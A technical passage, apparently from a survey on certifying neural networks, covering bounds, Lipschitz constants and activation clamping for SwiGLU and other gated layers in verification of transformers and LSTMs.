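To compare two perturbed outputs, start from $\Delta w = \bar u\,\Delta p + \bar p\,\Delta u$, where the bars mark averages over the two inputs. Since $(a+b)^2 \le (1+\tau)a^2 + (1+\tfrac1\tau)b^2$ for every $\tau > 0$,

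$$\Delta w^2 \;\le\; (1+\tau)\,U^2\Delta p^2 + \Big(1+\frac1\tau\Big)P^2\Delta u^2 .$$

Every choice of $\tau$ gives a valid constraint, with the coefficient $-1$ on $\Delta w^2$ that a gain proof needs. Together with the slope constraint and $\tau = P^2/(1.21\,U^2)$, it implies

$$|\Delta w| \le \sqrt{1.21\,U^2 + P^2}\;\sqrt{\Delta g^2 + \Delta u^2} .$$

For a neuron with $G = 2$ and $U = 1$, $P = 1.76$ and the Lipschitz bound is $2.08$. The true constant on this box is $2.07$, the length of the gradient at $g = 2$, $u = 1$. The split barely loosens the bound here because the gate is largest where its slope is also near its maximum.

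On a smaller box, the global slope bound is loose. With $G = 0.5$ and $U = 1$, the formula gives $1.14$, but the true constant is $0.80$. SiLU's slope on that interval stays between $0.26$ and $0.74$, and replacing $1.1$ with $0.74$ in the formula gives the true constant. A narrower sector tightens the gain bound in the same way. At $G = 2$, the ratio $p/g$ never exceeds $0.88$, so $|w| \le 0.88\,U|g|$.

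### What the split loses

The two constraints know the range of the gate and the range of its slope, but not which slope goes with which value. Let $g$ and $u$ rise together at the same rate on the box $|g| \le 2$, $|u| \le 1$. The output then changes at the rate

$$\mathrm{SiLU}'(g)\,u + \mathrm{SiLU}(g) ,$$

whose lowest value is $-0.5$, at $g = 0$ and $u = -1$. The split constraints also allow a gate of $-0.28$ with a slope of $1.1$, so they cannot rule out a rate of about $-1.4$. SiLU never has that combination: where the gate equals $-0.28$, its slope is zero. The loss matters for claims about the direction in which an output moves, and hardly at all for a plain Lipschitz constant.

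The split also does not use the fact that $g$ and $u$ come from the same token. One remedy is to split the function differently. Since $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$, the output is $w = \sigma(g)\,q$ with $q = gu$. This has the form of the original GLU, so $w(q-w) \ge 0$ for all inputs. Only $q$ now needs a local constraint, and the ellipsoid constraints for quadratic functions apply because $q$ is a quadratic function of the token. Suppose the two weight rows are orthonormal and the token lies in a ball of radius 2. Then $g^2 + u^2 \le 4$, which gives $|q| \le 2$ and hence $|w| \le 2$. The box $|g| \le 2$, $|u| \le 2$ gives only $|w| \le 3.52$, and the true maximum over the ball is about $1.62$.

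### Planes for the whole function

The same choice arose in LSTM verification before transformers became dominant. An LSTM cell contains the products $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ and $\sigma(x)\,y$. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) bounds each product directly between two planes. The ideal lower plane $Ax + By + C$ minimizes the volume between itself and the function over the box of possible $x$ and $y$. No formula gives this plane, so the verifier approximates it in two steps.

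The method first samples 100 points in the box and solves a small linear program for the plane's coefficients $A$, $B$ and $C$. The program minimizes the total gap at the sampled points while keeping the plane below the function at each of them. The plane may still rise above the function between samples, so the second step finds the exact minimum of the function minus the plane over the whole box and shifts the plane by that amount. For $\sigma(x)\,y$, this difference is linear in $y$, so its minimum lies on one of the two edges where $y$ is constant. For $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, the minimum can also lie inside the box, where setting both partial derivatives to zero gives a quartic equation in $\sigma(x)$. The shifted plane is a valid lower bound whichever points are sampled, and it approaches the ideal plane as the number of samples grows.

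The smallest volume does not guarantee the best certificate. Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with a cell that has one input $x$ in $[-1.2, 1.2]$ and two outputs, where the claim is $h_2 > h_1$. With one plane on each side of every product, the certified lower bound on $h_2 - h_1$ is $-0.11$, so the proof fails. They then cut the box along its diagonals into four triangles and repeat the linear program with samples from one triangle at a time, still requiring the plane to be valid on the whole box. For $h_2 = \sigma(o)\tanh(c)$, this produces two different lower planes,

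$$0.04\,o + 0.46\,c + 0.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.13\,o + 0.63\,c - 0.17 .$$

Gradient descent on the mixing weights settles on $0.10\,o + 0.58\,c - 0.11$. With similar mixtures for the other products, the certified difference rises to $0.01$, which proves the claim. The true minimum is about $0.10$. (The interval that the paper prints for $c$, $[-0.79, 0.62]$, does not fit the cell's own equations. These give roughly $[0.23, 0.77]$, and both planes are valid there.)

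SwiGLU is easier than the LSTM products, because $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$ is linear in $u$ and a plane needs checking only along the edges $u = U$ and $u = -U$. On the box $|g| \le G$, $|u| \le U$, one valid upper plane is

$$w \;\le\; \tfrac12U\,g + \mathrm{SiLU}(-G)\,u + \tfrac12\,GU .$$

No upper plane has a smaller mean gap, by the same corner argument as for a plain product. At the center, an upper plane must be at least the average of $w$ at $(G,U)$ and $(-G,-U)$, which is $\tfrac12U\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(G) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-G)\big) = \tfrac12GU$. For $G = 2$ and $U = 1$, the value at the center is 1. It is $1.02$ if the function is split, using the tightest lines around SiLU and the best mixture of McCormick planes for $pu$. Direct planes therefore reduce the mean gap by only 2% on a box like this one.

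### What current verifiers do with products

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the international competition for neural network verification in 2023 and 2024, gives multiplication its own linear bounds, separate from those of nonlinearities such as the sigmoid and the tanh. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, the part of the verifier that handles operations other than ReLU. If the proof fails, GenBaB splits the interval of one intermediate signal in two and bounds each half separately. Splitting one factor of a product at its midpoint halves the mean gap of a McCormick plane, since that gap is the product of the two factors' half-widths. When a signal feeds several operations, as the cell state of an LSTM feeds both a multiplication and a tanh, GenBaB picks the split that minimizes the total gap of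 their bounds.

The split verifier proved more than the direct planes on the LSTMs that both could handle. The table counts verified images out of 100.

| Model | Direct planes (Ryou and colleagues) | Split, no branching | Split, with branching | Images that survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
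| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

The table shows that a good search over split bounds can help more than tighter planes for the individual product. It does not isolate the effect of splitting, because it compares whole verifiers and α,β-CROWN also tunes its linear bounds throughout the network.

Branching helped vision transformers far more than LSTMs. Across four models, it raised the number of verified images from 22 to 242, out of 300 on which an attack had failed. But these models have ReLU feed-forward layers, and branching on the ReLU neurons alone verified 235. A SwiGLU network has no ReLUs, so any gain would have to come from branching on the inputs to SiLU and to the products.

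Shi, Jin and colleagues list no models with a gated feed-forward layer. Their method covers every operation in such a layer, but the result depends on how the verifier splits up the gate. If the verifier has no bounds for SiLU and computes it as $g$ times $\sigma(g)$, it applies the McCormick inequalities to two factors that both depend on $g$. On $|g| \le 2$, these inequalities allow any gate value between $-0.76$ and $0.76$ at $g = 0$, while linear bounds on SiLU itself allow only 0 to $0.76$.

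All of these methods are linear. Among semidefinite methods, those of Fazlyab and colleagues and Raghunathan and colleagues certify networks with coordinatewise activations, and Ataei's certifies single attention heads, so none of the three certifies a SwiGLU network. The split constraints would fit into the program of Fazlyab and colleagues, with the token, the gates $p$ and the outputs $w$ stacked in one vector. Size is the obstacle, because a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 hidden coordinates would need a matrix with 36,865 rows.

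### A norm bound for a normalized SwiGLU block

Bounds that use only the norms of the weight matrices cost almost nothing to evaluate at that size. Pethick derives one for models that apply the same block many times in a row, where a block that enlarges differences could make them grow at every pass. For a SwiGLU block that first normalizes its input,

$$\mathrm{Lip} \;\le\; \sqrt d\,\omega\,\|W_o\|\,\Big(1.1\,\|W_v\|_{2\to\infty}\|W_g\| + \|W_g\|_{2\to\infty}\|W_v\|\Big).$$

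Here $d$ is the dimension of the token, $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm (the largest singular value), and $\|W\|_{2\to\infty}$ is the length of the longest row. The constant $\omega$ depends on the normalization.

The bracket comes from the product rule. Let $z$ be the normalized token. If it moves in a direction $h$, the hidden vector changes at the rate

$$\big(W_vz\big)\odot\mathrm{SiLU}'(W_gz)\odot\big(W_gh\big) \;+\; \mathrm{SiLU}(W_gz)\odot\big(W_vh\big) .$$

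The length of a coordinatewise product $a \odot b$ is at most the largest entry of $a$ in absolute value times the length of $b$. Each entry of $W_vz$ is the dot product of one row of $W_v$ with $z$, so the largest is at most $\|W_v\|_{2\to\infty}|z|$. The length of $W_gh$ is at most $\|W_g\|\,|h|$. Since the slope of SiLU is at most $1.1$, these bounds give the first term of the bracket, multiplied by $|z|$. The second term follows in the same way from $|\mathrm{SiLU}(t)| \le |t|$. In both terms, a row norm bounds the entries of one factor and a spectral norm bounds the length of the other.

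The remaining factor is $|z|$, whose growth leaves an unnormalized block without a global slope bound. Pethick uses the normalization $z = x/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, where $r = |x|/\sqrt d$ is the root-mean-square size of the input's entries. The normalized vector has length $\sqrt d\,r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. The normalization multiplies the size of small input changes by at most $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, so $z$ becomes less sensitive to the input as it gets longer. The product of the length and this bound is $\sqrt d\,r/(1+r^2)$, which peaks at $r = 1$ with the value $\sqrt d/2$, so $\omega = \tfrac12$.

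Ordinary RMSNorm divides by $\sqrt{\epsilon + r^2}$ with a much smaller $\epsilon$. For a gain of 1, the same calculation gives $\omega = 1/(2\sqrt\epsilon)$, which is 500 at $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. This worst case occurs at $r = 0.001$. For inputs with $r \geq 1$, the local slope satisfies the bound with $\omega$ close to 1.

Either factor in each of the two product-rule terms can take the row norm, so there are four valid bounds. One of them uses only the gate's row norm and the value branch's spectral norm, and replaces the bracket with $2.1\,\|W_g\|_{2\to\infty}\|W_v\|$. If both spectral norms are 1 and the row norms are $0.1$ for the gate and $0.5$ for the value branch, the original bracket is $0.65$ and this one is $0.21$. All four bounds are equal when $W_g$ and $W_v$ have the same ratio of row norm to spectral norm.

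### Numbers for a block of realistic width

Let $d = 4096$ and $\omega = \tfrac12$, so that $\sqrt d\,\omega = 32$. Suppose $\|W_o\| \le 1$ and that $W_g$ and $W_v$ both have row norms up to $r$ and spectral norms up to $s$. The Lipschitz bound is then $67.2\,rs$. For a non-expansive block, one that never increases the distance between two inputs, it certifies

$$rs \le \frac{1}{67.2} \approx 0.015 .$$

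Pethick initializes small language models with random entries of standard deviation $0.02$. A matrix with 16,384 rows and independent entries of that standard deviation has row norms near $1.28$ and a spectral norm near $3.84$. Their product is $4.9$, about 330 times the limit set by the requirement.

How to divide the budget between $r$ and $s$ depends on the shape of the matrix. If all $d$ singular values equal $s$ and all $m$ rows have length $r$, the sum of the squared entries is both $ds^2$ and $mr^2$, so $r/s = \sqrt{d/m}$. With four times as many rows as columns, the row norm is half the spectral norm, and the budget allows $s \approx 0.17$ and $r \approx 0.086$. A bound that uses only spectral norms would be twice as high for such matrices, because $s$ would replace $r$.

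Most of the slack comes from the largest-entry step. The bound allows for a token that points exactly along one row of $W_v$, and it multiplies every coordinate by the largest entry of $W_vz$ that such a token produces. For the matrices just described, this maximum is $\sqrt d = 64$ times the root-mean-square entry of $W_vz$.

The limit of 1 is also stricter than some uses require. Pethick shows that if each pass averages the block's output equally with a fixed copy of the encoded input, the repeated computation contracts as long as the block's constant is below 2. That doubles the budget to about $0.03$. An ordinary residual connection makes the bound worse, because adding a block with constant $L$ to its input gives a constant of up to $1 + L$, which exceeds 1 for any $L > 0$.

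### Training for a larger certified radius

Pethick tested whether limiting row norms helps training on a synthetic task. The inputs were random Gaussian vectors with 64 coordinates. A fixed teacher, a SwiGLU block with 256 hidden units and random weights, sorted them into ten classes. Pethick then trained a second block of the same size for 1,000 steps to reproduce the labels. Four training methods kept the weights inside different sets. The main comparison was between training with the optimizer Muon under a spectral norm limit and training under a joint limit on row and spectral norms with the same product $rs$.

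After training, the same Lipschitz formula was applied to the actual weights to get a constant for the whole network. Each test point's certified radius was the gap between its two highest class scores, divided by $\sqrt2$ times this constant. The $\sqrt2$ appears because the gap is a difference of two outputs. Misclassified points counted as zero. Among runs with at least 70% accuracy, the largest median radius was $0.00475$ with the joint limit and $0.00397$ with the spectral limit, a factor of $1.2$ that did not change when one seed trained three times as long. Adam with a limit on each entry reached $0.00252$. The joint limit also allowed a higher maximum accuracy, 79.3% against 77.1%.

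These are small radii, since the inputs have a typical length of 8. The improvement also depended on the task needing many hidden units. When only 8 of the teacher's 256 hidden units were active, the two limits did equally well ($0.00525$ and $0.00534$ at 85% accuracy, within the variation between seeds). Under a tight spectral limit alone, spreading weight evenly over all rows makes each row short and its activations small, so training concentrates the weight in a few directions. With a wider teacher, quadrupling the student's width raised accuracy from 68% to 73% under the joint limit but left it flat under the spectral limit, at 56% and then 55%. With a budget 16 times as large, the spectral limit no longer held accuracy back in this way.

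### Squared ReLU and gated attention

A squared ReLU layer, $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(t)^2$, needs no constraint for a product of two signals. On $|t| \le T$, the function lies in the sector $[0,T]$ and has slopes between 0 and $2T$. Its norm bound is nevertheless almost the same as that of SwiGLU. Without biases, Pethick obtains

$$2\sqrt d\,\omega\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_1\|_{2\to\infty},$$

where $W_1$ comes before the activation and $W_2$ after it. The slope $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ multiplies each coordinate as a gate would, which is why the row norm appears again. For $d = 4096$, $\omega = \tfrac12$ and $\|W_2\| \le 1$, a non-expansive block needs $rs \le 0.0156$, compared with $0.0149$ for SwiGLU.

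Some recent models also multiply the output of each attention head by a sigmoid gate computed from the token. The gate stays between 0 and 1 and has slopes of at most $\tfrac14$, so only the signal it multiplies needs a limit. If the combined head outputs have Lipschitz constant $L_U$ and length at most $M$ at every token, the gated layer has a constant of at most

$$\|W_O\|\,\Big(L_U + \frac M4\,\|W_a\|_{2\to\infty}\Big),$$

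where $W_a$ computes the gates and $W_O$ is the output matrix. The spectral norm of $W_a$ does not appear. A change in the token moves each gate by at most a quarter of its row norm times the size of the change, and the largest such movement then multiplies a vector of length at most $M$. For a single head with $d = 4096$ and a value matrix of spectral norm 1, $M$ is at most 64, so gate rows no longer than $\tfrac1{16}$ add at most 1 to the bracket.

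The attention scores can add far more than that. To bound $L_U$, Pethick replaces the softmax with a normalization that makes each row and column of the attention matrix sum to one, and scales the scores to stay between $-B$ and $B$. For a single head with a value matrix of norm 1, this gives $L_U \le 1 + 2Be^{4B}$, which is about $1.3$ at $B = 0.1$ and $110$ at $B = 1$. With $H$ such heads, which can attend to different tokens, the bounds on $M$ and $L_U$ are both $\sqrt H$ times as large.

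## Where the bounding set comes from

A local constraint is guaranteed to hold only when the signals stay inside its bounding set, so every certificate that uses one also needs a proof that they do. The proof can start from a limit on how far the input may move from a known example, or from a part of the network that limits the signals for every input. Ranges measured on sample data are often narrower than the ranges the network guarantees, but they may not hold for inputs outside the sample.

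### Bounds propagated from a perturbation

The certificates for text classifiers and for the heads of GPT-2 cover a small ball around one known input. Suppose a normalized token has 4,096 coordinates and length 64, and can move by 1% of its length, or 0.64. The output of a projection row of norm 1 then changes by at most 0.64 in either direction. If the gate and the value branch both have such rows, the McCormick inequalities on their product are off by at most $0.64^2 \approx 0.41$.

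A verifier repeats this step layer by layer. The constraints for one layer hold on the set computed for its inputs, and the verifier uses them to compute a set for its outputs, which becomes the bounding set of the next layer. Within one pass through the network no signal returns to an earlier layer, so the argument isn't circular. (A stability proof has to show separately that the state never leaves its set.) However, the slack in each layer widens the sets in all later ones, and the result covers only inputs near one example, so a different prompt needs a new computation.

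### Bounds that hold for every input

Most large models normalize each token before the attention and feed-forward layers. RMSNorm, the usual method, turns the vector $x$ into

$$z = \frac{g\,x}{\sqrt{\epsilon + r^2}}, \qquad r = \frac{|x|}{\sqrt d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |z| = g\sqrt d\;\frac{r}{\sqrt{\epsilon + r^2}} \;<\; g\sqrt d .$$

Here $g$ is a learned scale factor, the gain of the normalization. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a projection row $a$ gives a signal of at most $g\sqrt d\,|a|$. For $d = 4096$, a gain of 1 and a row of norm 1, the limit is 64, and a product of two such signals can reach 4,096. Rows of 4,096 independent random entries with standard deviation 0.02, as in the earlier SwiGLU example, have norms near 1.28, which raises the limits to 82 and about 6,700.

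Both signals can reach 64 together only if their rows $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction. For unit rows at an angle $\theta$, the largest value of $(a\cdot z)(b\cdot z)$ over the ball is $\tfrac12 d\,(1+\cos\theta)$, which is 2,048 for perpendicular rows. A box around the two signals ignores the angle between the rows, which a constraint on the ball of tokens can take into account.

In practice each coordinate has its own gain. Using the largest gain for all of them gives a valid bound, but multiplying each weight in a row by its coordinate's gain and taking the norm of the result gives a tighter one, and the difference can be large. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that is the input to the normalization, are very large for almost every token.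 The gains at those coordinates are tiny, in one case 0.006 where the average was about 1.

Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 1,000 with a gain of 0.006, and all the others are 1 with a gain of 1. The large coordinate dominates $r$, so normalization shrinks the others to about 0.064, and the normalized token has length about 4 instead of 64. Ordinary tokens may therefore stay far inside the ball of radius $\sqrt d$. A certificate for every input must still cover tokens without the large coordinate, unless another part of the network rules them out.

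In deep layers, the propagated interval of a signal may become wider than the interval from $-64$ to $64$. A verifier can then combine the two kinds of bound by intersecting the intervals.

### Ranges observed on data

Ranges are hard to measure for products because the largest values are rare. Liu (2026), in *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU*, trained a 300-million-parameter model and measured excess kurtosis, a statistic that is zero for a bell curve and grows when a few extreme values dominate. Penalizing large entries in the residual stream reduced it from 35.9 to 2.85 at the inputs of the attention projections, but only from 1,921 to 1,860 at the output of the SwiGLU product. Liu argues that even when both factors are bounded, their product can be as large as the two bounds multiplied together, so one rare large factor can still create an outlier. The experiment used a single training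 run, but with tails this heavy, the maximum in a sample depends on whether the sample includes a few unusual inputs.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report by StepFun, describes such inputs in a model with 196 billion parameters. Most of the model's layers contain 288 SwiGLU blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. During training, the activations of one or two experts in some of the deepest layers grew rapidly, while the median expert in the same layer stayed stable. The training loss barely reflected this growth. Certain frequent word pairs triggered the largest activations, so a test set without those pairs could have missed them.

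StepFun attributes the growth to a shortcut in which an expert specializes in one word pair. Such an expert can predict the second word almost with certainty, and because of the final normalization, training favors making its output large enough to dominate all other contributions to the sum. The gate and value vectors of these experts were not longer than those of normal experts, but the length of their coordinatewise product was close to the product of their lengths. This is possible only if both vectors concentrate on the same few coordinates. For example, if two vectors of length 10 are each spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates, their coordinatewise product has length about 3.2. If both have a single nonzero coordinate in the same place, the product has length 100.

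StepFun tried two ways to stop expert activations from growing. Weight clipping, which scales down an expert's projection matrix when its largest output exceeds a threshold, only delayed the growth. Activation clipping, which limits the size of each hidden coordinate before the output projection, kept the largest activations bounded in every layer. StepFun prefers activation clipping because it acts directly on the values that grow too large, and normal activations rarely reach the threshold.

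### Released models with clamped gates

Activation clipping can also supply the bounds for a certificate. A developer can choose the limit from data, and once the clamp is part of the network, the limit holds for every input, which a measured range does not guarantee. If a SwiGLU unit caps its gate input at 7 and keeps its value branch between $-7$ and $7$, its output stays below 49 in absolute value. The gate input needs no lower limit because SiLU never falls below about $-0.28$.

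The best-known example is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions in a footnote that their SwiGLU includes "clamping and a residual connection" but gives no limit. LLM Compressor's *gpt oss*, a documentation page for a model compression tool, puts it at 7, as do lecture slides from Oakland University. The unit computes

$$w = g\,\sigma(1.702\,g)\,(u + 1) ,$$

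where $g$ and $u$ are the clamped signals. The added 1 is the residual connection, and it shifts the second factor to the range from $-6$ to $8$. The output therefore lies between $-42$ and $56$, so the limit of 49 for plain SwiGLU does not apply. These models have tokens of dimension 2,880. With a gain of 1, rows of norm 1 and no biases, normalization alone would allow products of up to 2,880.

Two reports give their own limits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes clamps used throughout training in both the Flash and Pro versions, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model that clamps only the experts in which outliers appeared.

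| Model | Gate input | Value branch | Output stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | at most 7 | $-7$ to $7$, plus 1 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro | at most 10 | $-10$ to $10$ | 100 |
| InfiX-V1, some experts in the last three layers | clamped at 16 | clamped at 16 | 256 |

MiniMax-M3 uses the same form as gpt-oss, according to vLLM's documentation page *swiglu oai*, which leaves the limit as a parameter. A certificate for InfiX-V1 still needs another source of bounds for every unclamped expert.

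A penalty on large values during training does not provide a bounding set. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report from Yandex, describes an extra loss term on the experts' outputs that stabilized training. Such a term makes large values less likely, but the trained network can still produce them.

### What a clamp does for a certificate

SwiGLU has no global gain or slope bound, but with clamps it has both. With $U = 7$ and $P = \mathrm{SiLU}(7) \approx 7$, the slope formula for SwiGLU gives a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt{1.21\,U^2 + P^2} \approx 10.4$ for each hidden coordinate, valid for any two inputs. The product rule extends this to a whole layer. No entry of the clamped value branch or of the gate exceeds 7, and clamping never increases a slope, so as a function of the normalized token the layer satisfies

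$$\mathrm{Lip} \;\le\; 7\,\|W_o\|\,\big(1.1\,\|W_g\| + \|W_v\|\big) .$$

Row norms no longer appear, because they were only used to limit the entries. For $d = 4096$ and the normalization with $\omega = \tfrac12$, this improves on Pethick's bound when the row norms exceed $7/32 \approx 0.22$. With $\|W_o\| \le 1$ and the same random matrices, whose spectral norms are near 3.84, the bound falls from 330 to 56.

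A clamp is less useful for small perturbations. If the propagated interval for a signal is $[2.1, 3.4]$, a limit of 7 does not tighten it. The clamp helps when the intervals have grown wide, as they may in deep layers, or when the claim covers every input.

The price is a corner at each limit. A two-sided clamp $c(t)$ lies in the sector $[0,1]$ and has slopes in $[0,1]$, but these constraints alone would allow $c = 100$ at $t = 100$. The proof also needs $(7-c)(7+c) \ge 0$, which holds for every $t$. An exact description uses ReLU:

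$$\min(t, 7) = t - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-7), \qquad c(t) = -7 + \mathrm{ReLU}(t+7) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-7) .$$

The exact quadratic constraints for ReLU then apply. Each hidden coordinate needs three ReLUs, one for the gate and two for the value branch, so a layer with 16,384 hidden coordinates could need 49,152 more variables.

Most of the constraints for the clamp may be unnecessary. On an interval that doesn't contain a limit, the clamp is either the identity or a constant, and a verifier can replace the clamp with that function. If the interval $[l,h]$ contains the upper limit, 7, the best linear lower bound on $\min(t,7)$ is the line through its endpoints, which is too low by $(7-l)(h-7)/(h-l)$ at $t=7$. For $[6,8]$, this error is one half. Splitting the interval at 7 removes the error because the clamp is linear on each side.

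### Whether clamps hurt training

In the DeepSeek-V4 runs, clamping removed the outliers and made training more stable without hurting performance. The InfiX-V1 team added clamps partway through training, after sudden jumps in the loss, and set the limit well above the 99th percentile of the activations. The loss rose briefly and then fell below that of a run without clamps.

Clamping a signal guarantees its range but not stable training. In *PowLU*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that their SwiGLU model developed loss spikes after about 76,200 steps in 8-bit arithmetic. Switching to clamped SwiGLU during the run delayed the spikes to around step 77,000 but did not prevent them. Unclamped SwiGLU in 16-bit arithmetic remained stable over the same period, so numerical precision contributed to the problem.

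The effect of a clamp also depends on where it is placed. Qiu and colleagues clipped the residual stream in models with 2 billion parameters. Without clipping, its entries reached about 6,000. Limits of 10 and 100 made training diverge, and a limit of 1,000 caused frequent spikes and raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. They argue that the model uses the large entries to control the scale of the others through the normalization, as in the numerical example above, and that clipping removes this control.

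Gating the attention output gave the model another way to rescale its signals, which reduced the damage from clamping. Training converged even with a limit of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. A certificate hardly needs this clamp, because the next normalization limits the token's length however large the residual stream becomes.

### Gates with a bounded shape

A designer can also choose a gate function that is bounded without a clamp. PowLU, the replacement that Jiang and colleagues propose, keeps SiLU for $g \le 0$ and otherwise uses

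$$w = f(g)\,u, \qquad f(g) = g^{\,3/(\sqrt g + 1)}\,\sigma(g) .$$

They describe PowLU as unbounded, with roughly linear growth where SwiGLU grows quadratically. This is true when both branches receive the same input. The gate $f$ alone is bounded. It peaks at about 5.3 near $g = 13$ and then falls slowly toward 1. This gives the global gain bound $|w| \le 5.3\,|u|$. There is no global slope bound, because the slope with respect to $g$ is proportional to $u$. The gate also has a corner at $g = 0$, where its slope jumps from $\tfrac12$ to 0.

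PowLU removed the spikes in the 8-bit run. It scored higher than SwiGLU on 14 of 17 benchmarks in a model with 7.9 billion parameters, and on 12 of 17 in a model with 124 billion.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* tests MemGLU, whose gate, $c_0\tanh(g)/\cosh(g)$, approaches zero for large positive and negative inputs. The gate never exceeds $c_0/2$ in absolute value, so the output's absolute value is at most $\tfrac12c_0|u|$. MemGLU's loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's with 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher with 30 million, in all three runs at each size. These models are tiny, and MemGLU trained about 10% more slowly because it lacked optimized code.

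In the same experiments, capping the positive side of the gate in already trained SwiGLU models raised the loss by 0.03 at the smaller size and 0.12 at the larger. The InfiX-V1 clamps did no such lasting harm, but they affected only outliers, and the model kept training afterward. A developer who wants bounded gates for a certificate should therefore build them in before training ends.

The original GLU, whose sigmoid gate stays between 0 and 1, may be an even simpler choice. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, replacing SwiGLU with GLU raised the loss by 0.011 in the standard model but lowered it by 0.002 in models with gated attention.

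## How fast the bounds loosen as the set grows

When both factors of a product $w = xy$ range over $[-R, R]$, the product's slope and gain grow in proportion to $R$. The McCormick inequalities loosen faster, because their gap at the center is the product of the two half-widths and so grows like $R^2$.

Bounds from the other constraints for a single product or score also loosen quadratically as the set grows. In the earlier example with two-dimensional tokens, if all four numbers range over $[-R,R]$, the semidefinite bound is $2.83R^2$ and the true maximum is $2R^2$. A better constraint lowers the factor in front of $R^2$ but does not change the exponent.

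In a query-key score, the gaps of the coordinate products add up. With 64 coordinates, the scaling divides the sum by 8, so half-widths of $h$ in every coordinate give a gap of $64h^2/8 = 8h^2$. For $h = 0.1$ this is $0.08$, and for $h = 1$ it is 8. The softmax exponentiates the score $s$, so an error of $0.08$ changes $e^s$ by a factor of at most about $1.08$, while an error of 8 can change it by a factor of nearly 3,000.

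Linear bounds are proportionally tighter on small intervals around nonzero midpoints, because they reproduce the linear part of the product exactly. If $x$ stays within $\rho$ of 2 and $y$ within $\rho$ of 3, the linear part moves by up to $5\rho$, and the gap is $\rho^2$. The gap is 2% of that movement at $\rho = 0.1$ and 20% at $\rho = 1$.

For a whole attention layer, the Lipschitz constant on a ball of radius $R$ grows like $R^2$ when the number of tokens $n$ is fixed. The bound given earlier also contains a factor of about $\sqrt n$. Castin and colleagues show that any Lipschitz bound independent of $n$ must grow exponentially in $R^2$. A known bound for sequences of every length has the form $CR^2e^{CR^2}$, and they construct inputs whose local slope grows like $\tfrac12C'R^2e^{C'R^2}$, with $C'$ at least $C/16$. The tokens in these inputs take only two different values.

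### Growth from layer to layer

A bilinear gate turns signals of size $R$ into signals of size $R^2$. Each further layer squares the size, so the output of $L$ layers can grow like $R^{2^L}$. With $R = 2$ and five layers, this is $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion. SwiGLU grows at the same rate, since SiLU is close to the identity for large positive inputs. The output of attention grows only in proportion to $R$, because it is an average of the values.

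Small perturbations also grow quickly in such a stack. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by itself, and the input to the first layer can rise from 1 to $1.001$. The largest output after $L$ layers is $1.001^{2^L}$, which is $1.29$ for 8 layers, $2.8$ for 10, about 60 for 12 and about 13 million for 14. These are true worst cases, so no tighter relaxation could lower them.

Normalization stops the squaring by returning every token to a set of fixed size, however many layers came before. Castin and colleagues point out that this works in both common designs, which normalize either before each attention layer or after the preceding residual connection. With RMSNorm, one can take $R = 1$ by moving the gains and the factor $\sqrt d$ into the query, key and value matrices. This is mostly a change of notation, because the matrix that produces the scores grows by a factor of $d$ when the gains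 are 1.

If each layer together with its normalization has Lipschitz constant $K$, the certified half-widths can grow by a factor of $K$ per layer until they reach the limits that hold for every input. For $K = 2$ and 12 layers, the total factor is 4,096. Keeping the half-widths in the last layer below $0.1$ could then require an input perturbation below about $0.000024$. This growth is exponential in depth, but far slower than the doubly exponential growth without normalization.

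### Separate maxima add up

When a verifier bounds one operation at a time, its bounds loosen more than one would expect from the gap for a single product. Ataei analyzes this loss by subtracting the linear part of a computation and comparing bounds on what is left.

Let the perturbation $\delta$ range over a ball of radius $\rho$. Suppose that the remaining part is a sum of squares,

$$\Psi(\delta) = \tfrac12\sum_o \kappa_o\,(g_o\cdot\delta)^2 = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta, \qquad H = \sum_o \kappa_o\,g_og_o^\top,$$

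with one term per operation $o$ and every $\kappa_o \ge 0$. The vector $g_o$ describes how the operation's input depends on $\delta$. The true maximum of $\Psi$ is $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}(H)$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue.

Now bound each square by a linear function. The input $t = g_o\cdot\delta$ ranges over $[-\omega_o, \omega_o]$ with $\omega_o = \rho|g_o|$. A line above $\tfrac12\kappa_ot^2$ must reach at least $\tfrac12\kappa_o\omega_o^2$ at both ends of this interval, so it is at least that high at the center, where the square is zero. The unperturbed input, $\delta = 0$, puts every operation at its center at once. The combined bound is therefore at least

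$$\tfrac12\sum_o\kappa_o\omega_o^2 = \tfrac12\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H ,$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The ratio of the trace to the largest eigenvalue, called the effective rank, lies between 1 and the rank of $H$. It is 1 if all the operations respond to the same direction of $\delta$, and it is large if they respond to many different directions, since one perturbation cannot then push all of them to their extremes.

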